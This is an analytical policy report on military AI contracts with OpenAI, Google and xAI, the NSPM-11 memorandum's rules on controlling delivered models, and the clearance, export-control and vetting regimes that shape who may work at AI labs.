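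OpenAI says it is not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" or "non-safety trained" models under its classified agreement. But the Pentagon wanted more compliant models, according to contract papers that Biddle obtained through The Intercept's lawsuit. One document requires OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models for national security with "minimal refusal rates".

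OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny agreeing to that phrase. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed it in a draft and removed it when OpenAI objected. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said it wasn't the final version and promised to send the correct one, without saying when. A separate paper shows that on 6 February OpenAI and the government signed an expanded contract with the same version number.

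The denials are specific and the two parties now agree, so the phrase probably isn't in force. However, the classified agreement of 27 February has a section with the same heading about "Mission Models", and the government blacked out all of the section's text. Outsiders can therefore tell that the parties planned some kind of work on national security models, but not what OpenAI agreed to build.

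Even the rejected phrase is ambiguous. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute scientist who criticized the labs' advisory role, thinks it likely means little or no safeguards. It could also mean fewer mistaken refusals, such as refusing to summarize a Secret report for someone cleared to read it. The difference matters for requests about targets. When The Intercept asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to help rank targets for drone strikes, it declined. A version with fewer mistaken refusals might still decline, while one with hardly any safeguards would help.

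A Google spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the company provides "API access to our commercial models, including on Google infrastructure" (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*). An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model. The phrase "commercial models" suggests that Google didn't train a special Gemini for the Pentagon, though the same weights can behave quite differently with other filters. The word "including" leaves open the possibility that the models also run on machines Google doesn't operate.

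xAI has a product called Grok for Government, but it didn't answer Axios' questions about its classified agreement. Whether the Grok on classified networks has its own training, and who would hold its weights there, isn't public.

Axios reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI all agreed to lift their guardrails for ordinary users when the Pentagon uses their models for unclassified work. It doesn't say whether that meant the filters, the training or only the usage policy. OpenAI's statement about "guardrails off" concerns its classified deployment, so it doesn't contradict the Axios report.

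### The contracts compared

OpenAI published parts of its agreement the day after reaching it. The evidence on Google's agreement is weaker. The Information reported terms that Reuters could not verify, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* notes that the wording "any lawful government purpose" came from one anonymous source. Axios found a second source for the general standard. Google has confirmed only that it amended its existing contract and provides API access. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) adds that the parties signed on Monday, 27 April, while Google researchers were protesting. Little is public about xAI's terms beyond its acceptance of "all lawful use", reported in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). A Defense official confirmed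 to Axios that the company had signed.

| Term | OpenAI, February 2026 | Google, April 2026 | xAI, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes", with stated limits | "Any lawful government purpose" (reported) | "All lawful use" (reported) |
| Surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans | Language against mass surveillance; its legal force is disputed | Not public |
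| Weapons | Human control where law or policy already requires it | Language against autonomous weapons without human oversight; its legal force is disputed | Not public |
| Where the model runs | Cloud only | Through an API, including on Google's machines | Not public |
| Who sets the filters | OpenAI | Google, which must adjust them on request (reported) | Not public |
| Lab staff involved | Cleared engineers and safety researchers | Not public | Not public |
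| Veto over operations | None in the published text | Expressly none (reported) | Not public |

OpenAI's published clause on permitted uses lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", if the use complies with the law, operational requirements, and established safety and oversight protocols. The system may not direct an autonomous weapon alone where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", or take over other high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval under the same authorities. The clause doesn't add any requirement for human control or approval beyond those authorities.

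OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so its models must keep to those standards even if the government later relaxes them. The published text supports this only in part. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing such systems, but the sentence about human control mentions "Department policy" with no date. Unpublished clauses may settle the point in OpenAI's favor, but a government lawyer could read the published sentence as referring to whatever policy is in force. This matters in practice because in June the president ordered the Pentagon to update the autonomous weapons directive.

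The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and required intelligence work to comply with a list of laws and orders. These terms gave weak protection where the law is permissive. For example, American agencies can buy location data from commercial brokers in situations where they would need a warrant to demand it from a phone company. On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause prohibiting intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and another specifying that this rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

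The amendment therefore seems to forbid some uses that the law might allow. But because it uses the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", it probably doesn't cover information about Americans that an agency collects incidentally while watching foreigners, and the opening words of the first clause still tie it to applicable law.

OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the services, and that serving them would require a new agreement. OpenAI reports this assurance separately from the contract language it quotes, so it isn't clear whether the assurance is a contract term. The assurance also covers only this agreement. Intelligence agencies could already access OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Top Secret cloud, and OpenAI's statement doesn't mention those sales.

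The OpenAI and Google terms differ most in who controls the filters. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, so it could decline a Pentagon request to loosen a filter. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Fortune (2026) quotes a post by Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who wrote that Google "can't veto usage" and had accepted "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Turner had spent two months opposing the deal from inside the company, but his post may have drawn on the same press report, so it may not be independent confirmation.

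Google's contract reportedly gives it no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". A truck maker has no veto over where an army drives either, and few people would want it to have one. Unlike a truck, though, a model can have filters that block some requests because of their content. If the reports are right, Google gave up the contractual veto and agreed to give up the technical means of blocking a use on request. OpenAI gave the Pentagon much the same legal permission but kept the technical means.

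The Pentagon had a practical objection to such means. The official who spoke to Axios in February argued that the boundaries of mass surveillance and autonomous weapons were too unclear for the Pentagon to negotiate each case, and that it couldn't have Claude unexpectedly block an application. An officer who learns during an operation that a filter blocks her request may have no time to appeal.

### Can OpenAI verify its limits?

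OpenAI claims its cloud setup will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly because it runs and updates the classifiers. Its three red lines are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

A classifier checks the text of a request and an answer, which is often not enough to determine whether the use is allowed. Suppose an officer gives the system two lists of phone locations and asks which phones appear on both. This is routine intelligence work if the phones belong to foreign militants, but the March amendment forbids it if they belong to American protesters. The lists may contain only numbers and coordinates, in which case the classifier can't distinguish the two uses. A cleared OpenAI employee could ask whose phones they are, but the agency can reply that the employee has no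 need to know.

The volume of requests makes this harder, because false alarms can outnumber real ones when violations are rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that the system receives a million requests a month and 100 of them cross a red line. A classifier that catches 90 percent of the violations and wrongly flags one in a thousand permitted requests would raise about 1,090 alarms, of which 90 would be real. Staff would need facts that only the agency holds to tell which alarms were real, and the classifier would miss the other ten violations.

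An employee who finds a violation can report it to officials and colleagues who hold the right clearances and access, but not to an uncleared board member or the public. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. Someone with authority at the company would first have to learn of the breach, and might then be unable to explain the decision to the company's other leaders.

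OpenAI's setup offers more protection against crude violations than a usage policy alone. A classifier inside the classified system can automatically block a plainly forbidden request without anyone from the company reading it. But blocking some violations doesn't verify that none occurred, because a month without alarms could mean either that nobody misused the system or that the classifier missed the misuse.

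OpenAI relies heavily on the cloud-only rule to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons. It says such weapons need a model that runs on the device itself (edge deployment) and that the contract doesn't allow this. The rule would keep its models off a drone that has to fly without a connection, but it wouldn't by itself stop a model in a data center from choosing targets and sending them to a drone with simpler software. To prevent that, OpenAI would depend on its filters, its staff and the conditional clause about human control, so its statement that this use "cannot happen" seems too confident.

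Biddle argues that the drafting ultimately allows any use the government considers legal. This is largely right about weapons, where the published clause adds little to existing law and policy. It is too strong about surveillance since the March amendment, unless "consistent with applicable laws" turns out to cancel the limits that follow it. Khlaaf instead worries that private companies get to decide matters in warfare that are the state's responsibility, such as targeting recommendations or the limits on a state's use of force. If she is right, better verification by OpenAI would not solve the problem, because a company would still be choosing the rules.

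Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who resigned from DeepMind in October 2026, told the BBC that its oversight was "not sufficient or meaningful enough" for military and classified settings, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. He also said that Google seems to have little ability to monitor its systems after delivery. Google replied that it follows a consistent process for reviewing such contracts, including its acceptable use policies and AI principles. That review takes place before a contract is signed, so it does not answer Kirsch's complaint about monitoring after delivery.

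A lab that sells through another company may know even less. In early 2026 a senior official claimed that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether the military used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denied this and said it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners beyond routine technical discussions. Under either account, Anthropic seems to have had no regular way to learn which operations used its model.

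### What NSPM-11 requires

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, deals directly with control after delivery. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum and applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that run national security systems. Because it is an order to officials, it affects labs mainly through the contracts those officials write. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026)).

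The central rule is in section 2(c). Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary has the capability to do any of the following to an AI system that American personnel depend on for their missions:

- prevent its use;
- disable or degrade it;
- materially modify it without the federal government's knowledge and approval.

On a strict reading, the approval condition might apply only to modification, so no company could ever have the power to disable such a system. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) supports the more natural reading, that prior approval can permit any of these acts. The memorandum also doesn't define "materially" or what it means to "depend on" a system. A tool that one command uses to plan strikes would almost certainly count, but one that thousands of clerks find convenient might not.

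The word "capability" is hard to apply to cloud services, because whoever runs a server can switch it off. Taken literally, the rule would require an agency to have its own copy of a model on machines the maker doesn't control. But the rule allows contractual clauses as a means of compliance, so the drafters presumably accept a promise not to switch the model off. OpenAI's right to run and update its own filters is hard to reconcile with either reading, because a filter exists to prevent some uses.

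Section 3(b) requires officials to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They can terminate for default, which means the supplier is at fault and may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement, or for convenience, which doesn't involve fault. The rule covers subcontractors, so a lab that lost its direct contract might not be able to keep supplying the government through Palantir or a cloud company.

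Crowell & Moring reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum doesn't ban written usage policies, but officials could cite section 2(c) against a lab that builds its policy into a filter, because the filter prevents use. The words "repeatedly" and "pattern" suggest that one refusal shouldn't be enough, though the memorandum doesn't specify how many would be.

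Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year where they need the relationship for national security. Possible grounds include urgent operations, testing, the sharing of threat intelligence and other critical uses. The agency head must personally report each exception in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The memorandum doesn't specify whether an exception can be renewed. The provision makes sense if officials think they may need a company they would otherwise have to drop.

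Section 3(d) required a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September, the same deadline as for the new directive on autonomous weapons. The annex could narrow the public rules, add exceptions or impose further conditions on suppliers, and an uncleared lab executive could not know which.

Section 4(c) of the memorandum also tells the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form security partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days, or by 3 October. Officials may share intelligence about threats, help vet personnel, and stage mock attacks on AI systems with the labs. They may also help protect data centers, take part in security research that companies can't do alone, and give the kind of technical support that arms makers already get. One aim is to stop distillation, in which a competitor queries a model repeatedly to train a copy of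 it. The section doesn't require labs to accept the help, or to have a classified contract to receive it.

Several other provisions would spread a model further once the government has it. Agencies must make customized AI available across the national security agencies where possible, and set up exchanges for data and models that work on several classified networks. If a lab adapts a model for one office, many others could eventually use it, possibly without the lab's knowledge.

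Commentators disagree about how much the memorandum changes. Horowitz, writing alongside Nguyen, sees more continuity than change in the actual policy. The privacy group EPIC is harsher. Its notice, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), says the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The memorandum forbids only unauthorized or unlawful surveillance, which is less than OpenAI's March amendment seems to forbid.

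Agencies have since written other clauses that affect delivered models. In October 2026 the Pentagon gave its buyers standard contract language to enforce the president's order against ideological bias in AI. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*, contractors would have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an offending output, and buyers may ask about training, evaluations and safeguards. The underlying White House budget office rules don't bind national security systems but encourage agencies to apply them there where practicable, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

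The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government, is less strict about changes to a model than NSPM-11, which requires labs to ask permission first. Under a GSA clause in force since 19 October, suppliers have to notify the government of changes, according to The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). Suppliers keep ownership of their underlying models, but the government gets broad rights in custom developments (The Legal 500, *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause*, 2026).

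### Withdrawing a faulty model

Suppose Fernhill, the fictional lab from earlier sections, supplies a model that a military command uses to summarize sensor reports. While testing the public version, Fernhill's engineers find that it sometimes changes a "possible" identification to a "confirmed" one when reports are in a particular format. The government version has the same fault, so a planner could mistake a bus for a missile launcher. Fernhill withdraws the public version that afternoon and wants to withdraw the command's version too.

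Under a contract like OpenAI's, Fernhill runs the safety stack, so its cleared engineers can quickly add a filter that blocks reports in the dangerous format. This is a partial remedy while they prepare a repaired model. Withdrawing the model completely is harder to justify, because the right to terminate that OpenAI describes applies when the government breaks the terms, and here it hasn't. Fernhill could try to use its discretion over the filters to block every request, but the Pentagon would surely reply that the right to run safeguards doesn't include shutting the system down.

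Fernhill could stop the model if it ran on Fernhill's own machines, but it is doubtful that a contract with terms like those reported for Google would allow this. The command could argue that continuing to use the model is an operational decision, which Fernhill cannot veto. Fernhill could reply that it is only repairing a defective product. The reported promise to adjust filters doesn't resolve the dispute, because it requires Fernhill to act at the government's request but states no right to act without one.

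If Fernhill had signed on xAI's terms, the public record would not show whether it had to keep the model working, because "all lawful use" describes only what a customer may do with a working model. If Fernhill had sold through an intermediary, as Anthropic did with Palantir, it might have no access to the files. It could warn the intermediary, which would then have to decide whether to act under its own contract with the command.

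Once officials have written NSPM-11's rule into the contract, Fernhill must get federal approval before it disables or materially modifies the model, if the command depends on it. Even the quick filter might need approval, since it prevents one use of the system. The public text has no exception for dangerous faults and sets no deadline for the government to answer.

Approval might still come within the hour. The same memorandum requires systems to be reliable and "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also holds commanders responsible for lawful use. An officer who ignored a written warning from the manufacturer would be taking a serious personal risk.

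But the command might also have good reason to refuse. Suppose the model summarizes 400 reports a day and the fault affects one in 2,000. If approval takes three weeks, the model will handle 8,400 reports and produce about four false confirmations. If tired staff would otherwise do the work and make the same mistake once in 400 reports, withdrawing the model would lead to 21 false confirmations over the same period. The sensible course is probably to keep the model, block the bad format and check every confirmed identification by hand. But Fernhill doesn't know about the staff and the command can't easily judge the fault, so to agree on this they would have to share information, which secrecy rules make difficult.

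If officials refuse and Fernhill complies, a model that the company considers dangerous stays in use. Fernhill can put its warning in writing, offer a repaired version and decline the next contract. If it disables the model anyway, it has probably broken its contract, and the command could terminate for default, even though one withdrawal in good faith is hardly a "pattern of conduct". If other offices have obtained copies through the new model exchanges, withdrawing the model from one command wouldn't affect those copies.

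Fernhill's public withdrawal went smoothly only because the command had its own copy. If the command had used the same live service as everyone else, withdrawing the public version would have disabled a system the military depended on. Fernhill would have needed to get federal approval to withdraw its own consumer product or keep the faulty version running for the government alone. Google's description of API access to commercial models could be read as this kind of shared service. A lab can avoid the problem by specifying a separate version in the contract from the start, but it must then maintain that version for as long as the government wants it.

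## Who decides who may work on the models

Managers at a lab normally decide whom to hire and which employees may work on the models. Classified work limits that choice because only the government can grant a clearance. Export law limits it a little further by restricting what a lab may show its foreign staff. The power this gives the state depends on which jobs the rules cover. Officials have far more power over a lab if they can remove the people training its next model than if they can only remove people from its government sales team.

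### What outsiders know about cleared staff

No frontier lab is known to publish how many of its employees hold clearances. The government's totals for industry have no public breakdown by company.

Outsiders can learn more from job advertisements, and OpenAI's are unusually detailed. OpenAI wants its personnel security specialist, based in San Francisco or Washington, to keep records in the government's clearance databases, arrange access to SIPRNet and improve workflows to reduce backlogs. But nobody can work out from the specialist's "high-volume" queue how many cleared staff OpenAI has. One cleared engineer can generate a dozen entries a year through visit requests, briefings and reports, so 600 entries a year could come from 50 people with a dozen each or 600 people with one each.

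Another advertisement, OpenAI's *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO, Washington DC*, covers secure facilities in both cities. Applicants need an active Top Secret clearance with SCI access and a full-scope polygraph, a test that the CIA and NSA commonly require. OpenAI therefore probably expects to work with intelligence agencies, although it names no customer. The job also involves "sensitive R&D initiatives", which may be limited to projects for government customers or may include OpenAI's own research on future models. In the second case, the security program would extend beyond government work to the company's core research.

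When OpenAI described its Pentagon agreement, it promised "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop", as well as cleared engineers to help the government use the system. Safety and alignment researchers study how to make models behave as intended, and their work usually affects the public models too, so at least a few people with influence over OpenAI's main product presumably hold clearances. OpenAI hasn't said how many, or whether the classified work is their whole job.

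For the other labs, the evidence is mostly indirect.

| Lab | What points to cleared staff | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Clearance specialists, secure rooms, and promised cleared engineers and researchers | How many people, and how many of them train models |
| Anthropic | Custom Claude Gov models for classified customers | How much of the classified handling Palantir's and AWS's staff do instead |
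| Google | An isolated cloud approved for Secret and Top Secret work | Whether anyone who trains Gemini holds a clearance |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Years of launching military and intelligence satellites | Whether its cleared staff work on Grok |
| Meta | An executive who is also an Army Reserve officer | Whether any of its AI researchers hold clearances |

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that SpaceX's lawyers had advised against seeking a higher clearance for its chief executive, Elon Musk, because officials would ask about his drug use and his contacts with foreign leaders. SpaceX kept its classified contracts, and some of its employees had access that Musk lacked, so a company can evidently do secret work whose details its own leader may not see.

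### Former officials and part-time officers

Several labs have given senior roles to former national security leaders. Paul Nakasone, the former NSA director, joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee in June 2024. Anthropic started a national security advisory council in August 2025. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that its members include David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA.

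Unlike advisers, directors vote on a company's policy. Anthropic has since given a board seat to Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in President Trump's first White House. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* notes that the appointment followed a public quarrel in which David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused an Anthropic co-founder of "fearmongering". Anthropic may well have wanted a director who could repair relations, though there's no public evidence that officials asked for Liddell. A government can still influence a board without making a request if the company picks directors it hopes officials will like.

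Hiring from the previous administration is more common. The Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, has counted more than 100 senior Biden administration staff who moved to companies in the AI industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. Those the group counts at Anthropic include Joel Meyer, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, and three former National Security Council staff: Tarun Chhabra, Benjamin Della Rocca and Kristine Lee. The group thinks the companies are preparing for a future Democratic administration.

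If so, these hires are poor evidence of state control. Hiring former Biden officials gives the Trump administration no leverage over a lab, and a company that hires them wants to influence the government. The total also covers large companies for which AI is only one business, so it is weak evidence about any particular lab.

Army Reserve commissions create a more direct tie. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising another AI company. They were to serve about 120 hours a year and advise the Army on technology. The Army said they would stay out of projects that could benefit their companies.

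Reservists must obey orders on duty, and the president can call them to active service. But the Army can't order Bosworth to change a Meta product, and federal law doesn't treat an off-duty reservist as a government employee. Four part-time advisers also fall far short of the "entwinement" in *Brentwood*. The commissions probably matter more as a channel for information, since the executives learn what the Army wants and its generals gain colleagues to call at the labs.

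### Why a clearance gives the government power

William Greene was the general manager of an engineering company that worked for the Navy. In 1953 the Navy withdrew his clearance over alleged Communist associations, relying partly on informants he couldn't question, and asked the company to bar him from its classified projects. The company had no other use for him and dismissed him. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorized a procedure that kept him from questioning the informants. President Eisenhower responded with an order under which contractors' employees normally receive a statement of reasons and a chance to contest it.

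That gave employees a fairer procedure but little chance of persuading a judge to reverse the result. Thomas Egan was a laborer at a Navy submarine facility in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking, then dismissed him because his job required one. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that reviews federal dismissals could not reconsider the Navy's reasons for the denial. The board could check only matters such as whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures.

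In *Egan*, the Court wrote that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance". It reasoned that a clearance rests on a prediction about whether someone might reveal secrets, and that the executive branch has the expertise and responsibility to make it. Such predictions are hard to disprove, and lower courts have since applied *Egan* to many other clearance disputes, so a lab would have great difficulty arguing that officials had simply misjudged one of its researchers.

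The government can also use this power against a whole company. In an April 2025 memorandum, President Trump ordered officials to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had led the federal cybersecurity agency during the 2020 election and had rejected claims that the election was rigged. Trump also ordered them to suspend the clearances of people at organizations associated with Krebs while they reviewed those clearances. He named SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where Krebs was an executive, though he didn't accuse its other employees of anything.

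SentinelOne promised to cooperate. It said fewer than ten of its roughly 2,800 employees held clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business, but its shares fell by about 7 percent the next day. Krebs resigned a week after the memorandum, saying he needed to fight the matter outside the company.

In this case, officials used clearances to pressure SentinelOne over Krebs, one of its leaders, even though the company barely relied on classified work. But it isn't clear that the suspensions made Krebs leave. The same memorandum ordered an investigation of his time in government, which gave him a strong reason to concentrate on his own defense. SentinelOne also sold to government customers, so it may have worried about losing that business as well as its clearances.

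A company that challenges a suspension in court might do better. In May 2025 a federal judge struck down a presidential order against the law firm Perkins Coie, including an instruction to suspend its lawyers' clearances. She found that the president had retaliated against the firm for its clients and views. The government appealed. The ruling suggests that *Egan* doesn't protect officials who use clearances to punish speech, but a lab would need evidence of that motive. The suspension order against SentinelOne stated the motive fairly openly, but a more careful official could leave it out. Even a lab that expected to win might have to work for months without its cleared staff.

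### Foreign researchers and export law

A clearance normally requires US citizenship, which many of the best AI researchers in the United States don't have. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also cites MacroPolo, which tracks AI talent and found that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier.

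These figures don't measure how many people the government could exclude, because the 70 percent includes Americans who can hold a clearance, such as a naturalized citizen born in Shanghai or an American with a doctorate from Oxford. The labs don't publish figures on their own staff, who may differ from conference authors. But even if only half of the 70 percent were foreign persons under export law, that would be 35 percent of leading researchers, far more than a lab could easily replace.

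Export law affects these employees even at a lab with no classified work. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's country. Chipmakers, aerospace companies and universities have been subject to the rule for decades. They use technology control plans, written procedures that set who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. In these plans, the Commerce Department's export office looks for physical and information security, staff screening, training, self-evaluation and a commitment from management.

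Just Security recommends that labs log what staff ask their internal models and what the models answer, because a model can produce controlled information that nobody had stored. This might happen during a test of whether the model can help someone build a weapon. A chipmaker can put controlled drawings in a restricted folder and record who opens it, but that method would miss information a model generates. Internal models are often more capable than the public versions and have fewer restrictions.

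If a foreign employee needs controlled technology, the lab may have to apply for a license for that person and keep them away from the work until officials decide. Some exceptions cover nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Technical data about weapons falls under the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and the government's policy is to deny ITAR licenses for Chinese nationals. A lab might have to keep them off certain weapons tests but could still let them use the model for other work.

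Citizenship is a crude guide to risk. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen and lawful permanent resident, of hiding a recorder in a conference room. Export law doesn't treat permanent residents as foreign persons, so the deemed-export rule wouldn't have restricted what he saw.

Employers also generally can't hire only citizens as a precaution, because federal law bars them from discriminating by citizenship against refugees and certain other workers unless a law or government contract requires it. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for allegedly discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying and refusing to hire them. SpaceX had argued that export rules limited whom it could hire, but those rules treat refugees and people with asylum much like citizens. The department dropped the case in 2025. A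 lab with a classified contract can lawfully require citizenship for jobs that need a clearance.

### Matching the vetting to the job

Graded vetting means checking people more thoroughly if they could do more harm. Under the scheme Just Security proposes, most employees would need only checks of their immigration status and government watch lists. People who use unreleased models or test models for dangerous cyber or weapons abilities would answer questions about substantive foreign contacts, such as regular travel to certain countries or business ties there. The few people able to move raw weights or disable safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

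The proposed standard for Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest of RAND's levels, similarly combines graduated vetting with monitoring and access controls. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to reach that level, covering personnel security as well as hardware, software and facilities.

Graded vetting requires a lab to know who has access to what. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could see the technical details behind many projects. If so, a junior engineer could be as useful to a spy as a senior researcher, and OpenAI would have to vet thousands of people thoroughly or restrict their access first.

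OpenAI had already restricted some access by July 2025. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* describes "information tenting", in which only employees whom OpenAI had formally "read in" to a project could discuss it. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI isolated its most sensitive models but left much of its other work open. Tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

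Even with good compartments, the middle group could be large. Engineers at a lab often use its newest internal model for ordinary programming before it is released to the public. If everyone who uses an unreleased model must answer questions about foreign contacts, that might include most of the technical staff. The proposal would work better if it distinguished between using a model with its safeguards on and deliberately pushing one to produce dangerous answers.

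### Whether the state should help with vetting

Companies can check a candidate's employment history, but they can't search intelligence files for ties to a foreign spy service. The security partnerships in NSPM-11 include help with vetting. The NSA is to take part through its AI Security Center, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

Supporters of government help often start from the view that a theft from a lab would harm the whole country. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. IFP, a Washington think tank, has proposed that the government help builders, operators and users of advanced AI data centers with personnel screening, among other things.

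Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that uses an outside firm to investigate a candidate must tell the candidate the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these duties can prevent checks for foreign influence, because companies shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject.

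The law doesn't forbid screening. These duties apply when an outside firm prepares the report, so a rich lab can do more of the work with its own investigators, though other privacy and employment laws still apply. Just Security suggests two ways around the remaining difficulty. The government could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation about access, or Congress could override the state's procedural rules for a narrow set of AI jobs.

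A recommendation without reasons is a serious problem because it can become a veto in practice. Suppose the NSA advises Fernhill, the fictional lab from earlier sections, not to let a researcher handle its weights. Fernhill can legally ignore the advice, but its executives would almost certainly follow it, because if the researcher later stole something, they would have to explain why they had ignored a warning. Greene at least knew that the Navy had withdrawn his clearance, but this researcher might never learn that the NSA had been involved.

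An agency could also apply a broader standard than the lab would. According to The Information, as cited by Just Security, administration officials discussed barring foreign employees from frontier models but dropped the idea from a June executive order after companies objected. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic that month briefly had the same effect for two models. A lab that asked such officials for help vetting individual foreign employees might get a stricter policy toward all of them. After the SentinelOne order, employees could also reasonably worry that officials would consider their politics.

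Government help with vetting would be easier to defend with limits. The government could advise only on the few jobs with direct access to weights or safeguards, confirm that it had considered only foreign ties and similar risks, and give rejected employees a hearing before someone outside the agency. It could also explain its concerns to a cleared security officer at the lab, who could judge whether a different role would reduce the risk. That would leave more of the decision with the lab but require more cleared staff. NSPM-11's offer of "assisting with personnel vetting" doesn't settle any of these points.

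### Travel limits in China

In February 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travelers might reveal secrets, or that American authorities might detain an executive and use the case in negotiations. People who went anyway were supposed to report their plans in advance and brief officials when they returned.

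The Information reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, had restricted travel by some employees and that its parent company was holding their passports. A year later, the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had barred two founders of Manus, an AI company Meta was buying, from leaving China while officials reviewed the sale.

All three reports rely on unnamed sources, and the Chinese government hasn't published a travel rule for AI researchers. The reports describe different restrictions: official advice, an employer's practice, and an order during one investigation. Together they make it likely that some prominent people in Chinese AI can't travel freely, but they don't show that China confines its AI researchers as a group. Many Chinese researchers still work abroad.

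Americans with clearances have to report foreign trips too, and a trip that worries officials can put the clearance at risk. They can give up the clearance, leave the job and travel as they like, but they must still keep the secrets they learned. If the reports from China are right, a founder there can't escape the travel restriction by resigning. China also seems able to impose such limits on a company's staff without having a contract with the company.

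The comparison matters for American policy because both countries want the same researchers. Just Security warns that treating foreign staff as suspects would push them toward China, which recruits heavily abroad. That danger is real, but the reported travel limits make China less attractive to people who value being free to leave. Researchers driven away by American rules might be more likely to choose Canada or Britain.

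### How much of a lab would need clearances

Once a lab could no longer build its main models without government-approved staff, the state would in effect decide its hiring. The percentage of all employees who are approved can't show whether a lab has reached that point, because most employees don't train models.

Suppose Fernhill has 2,000 employees, of whom 300 train and test its models. Of these, 180 are US citizens. One in ten of the citizens fails or refuses vetting, which leaves 162 people who can hold a clearance.

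If classified work requires 30 cleared people from the core group, Fernhill can choose them from the 162 and leave everyone else where they are. If it requires 162, Fernhill needs every eligible person it has. Beyond that, it must replace researchers it already employs with people whom the government will accept. In this example, the limit is 54 percent of the core group but only about 8 percent of the company:

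162 ÷ 300 = 54 percent

162 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 8 percent

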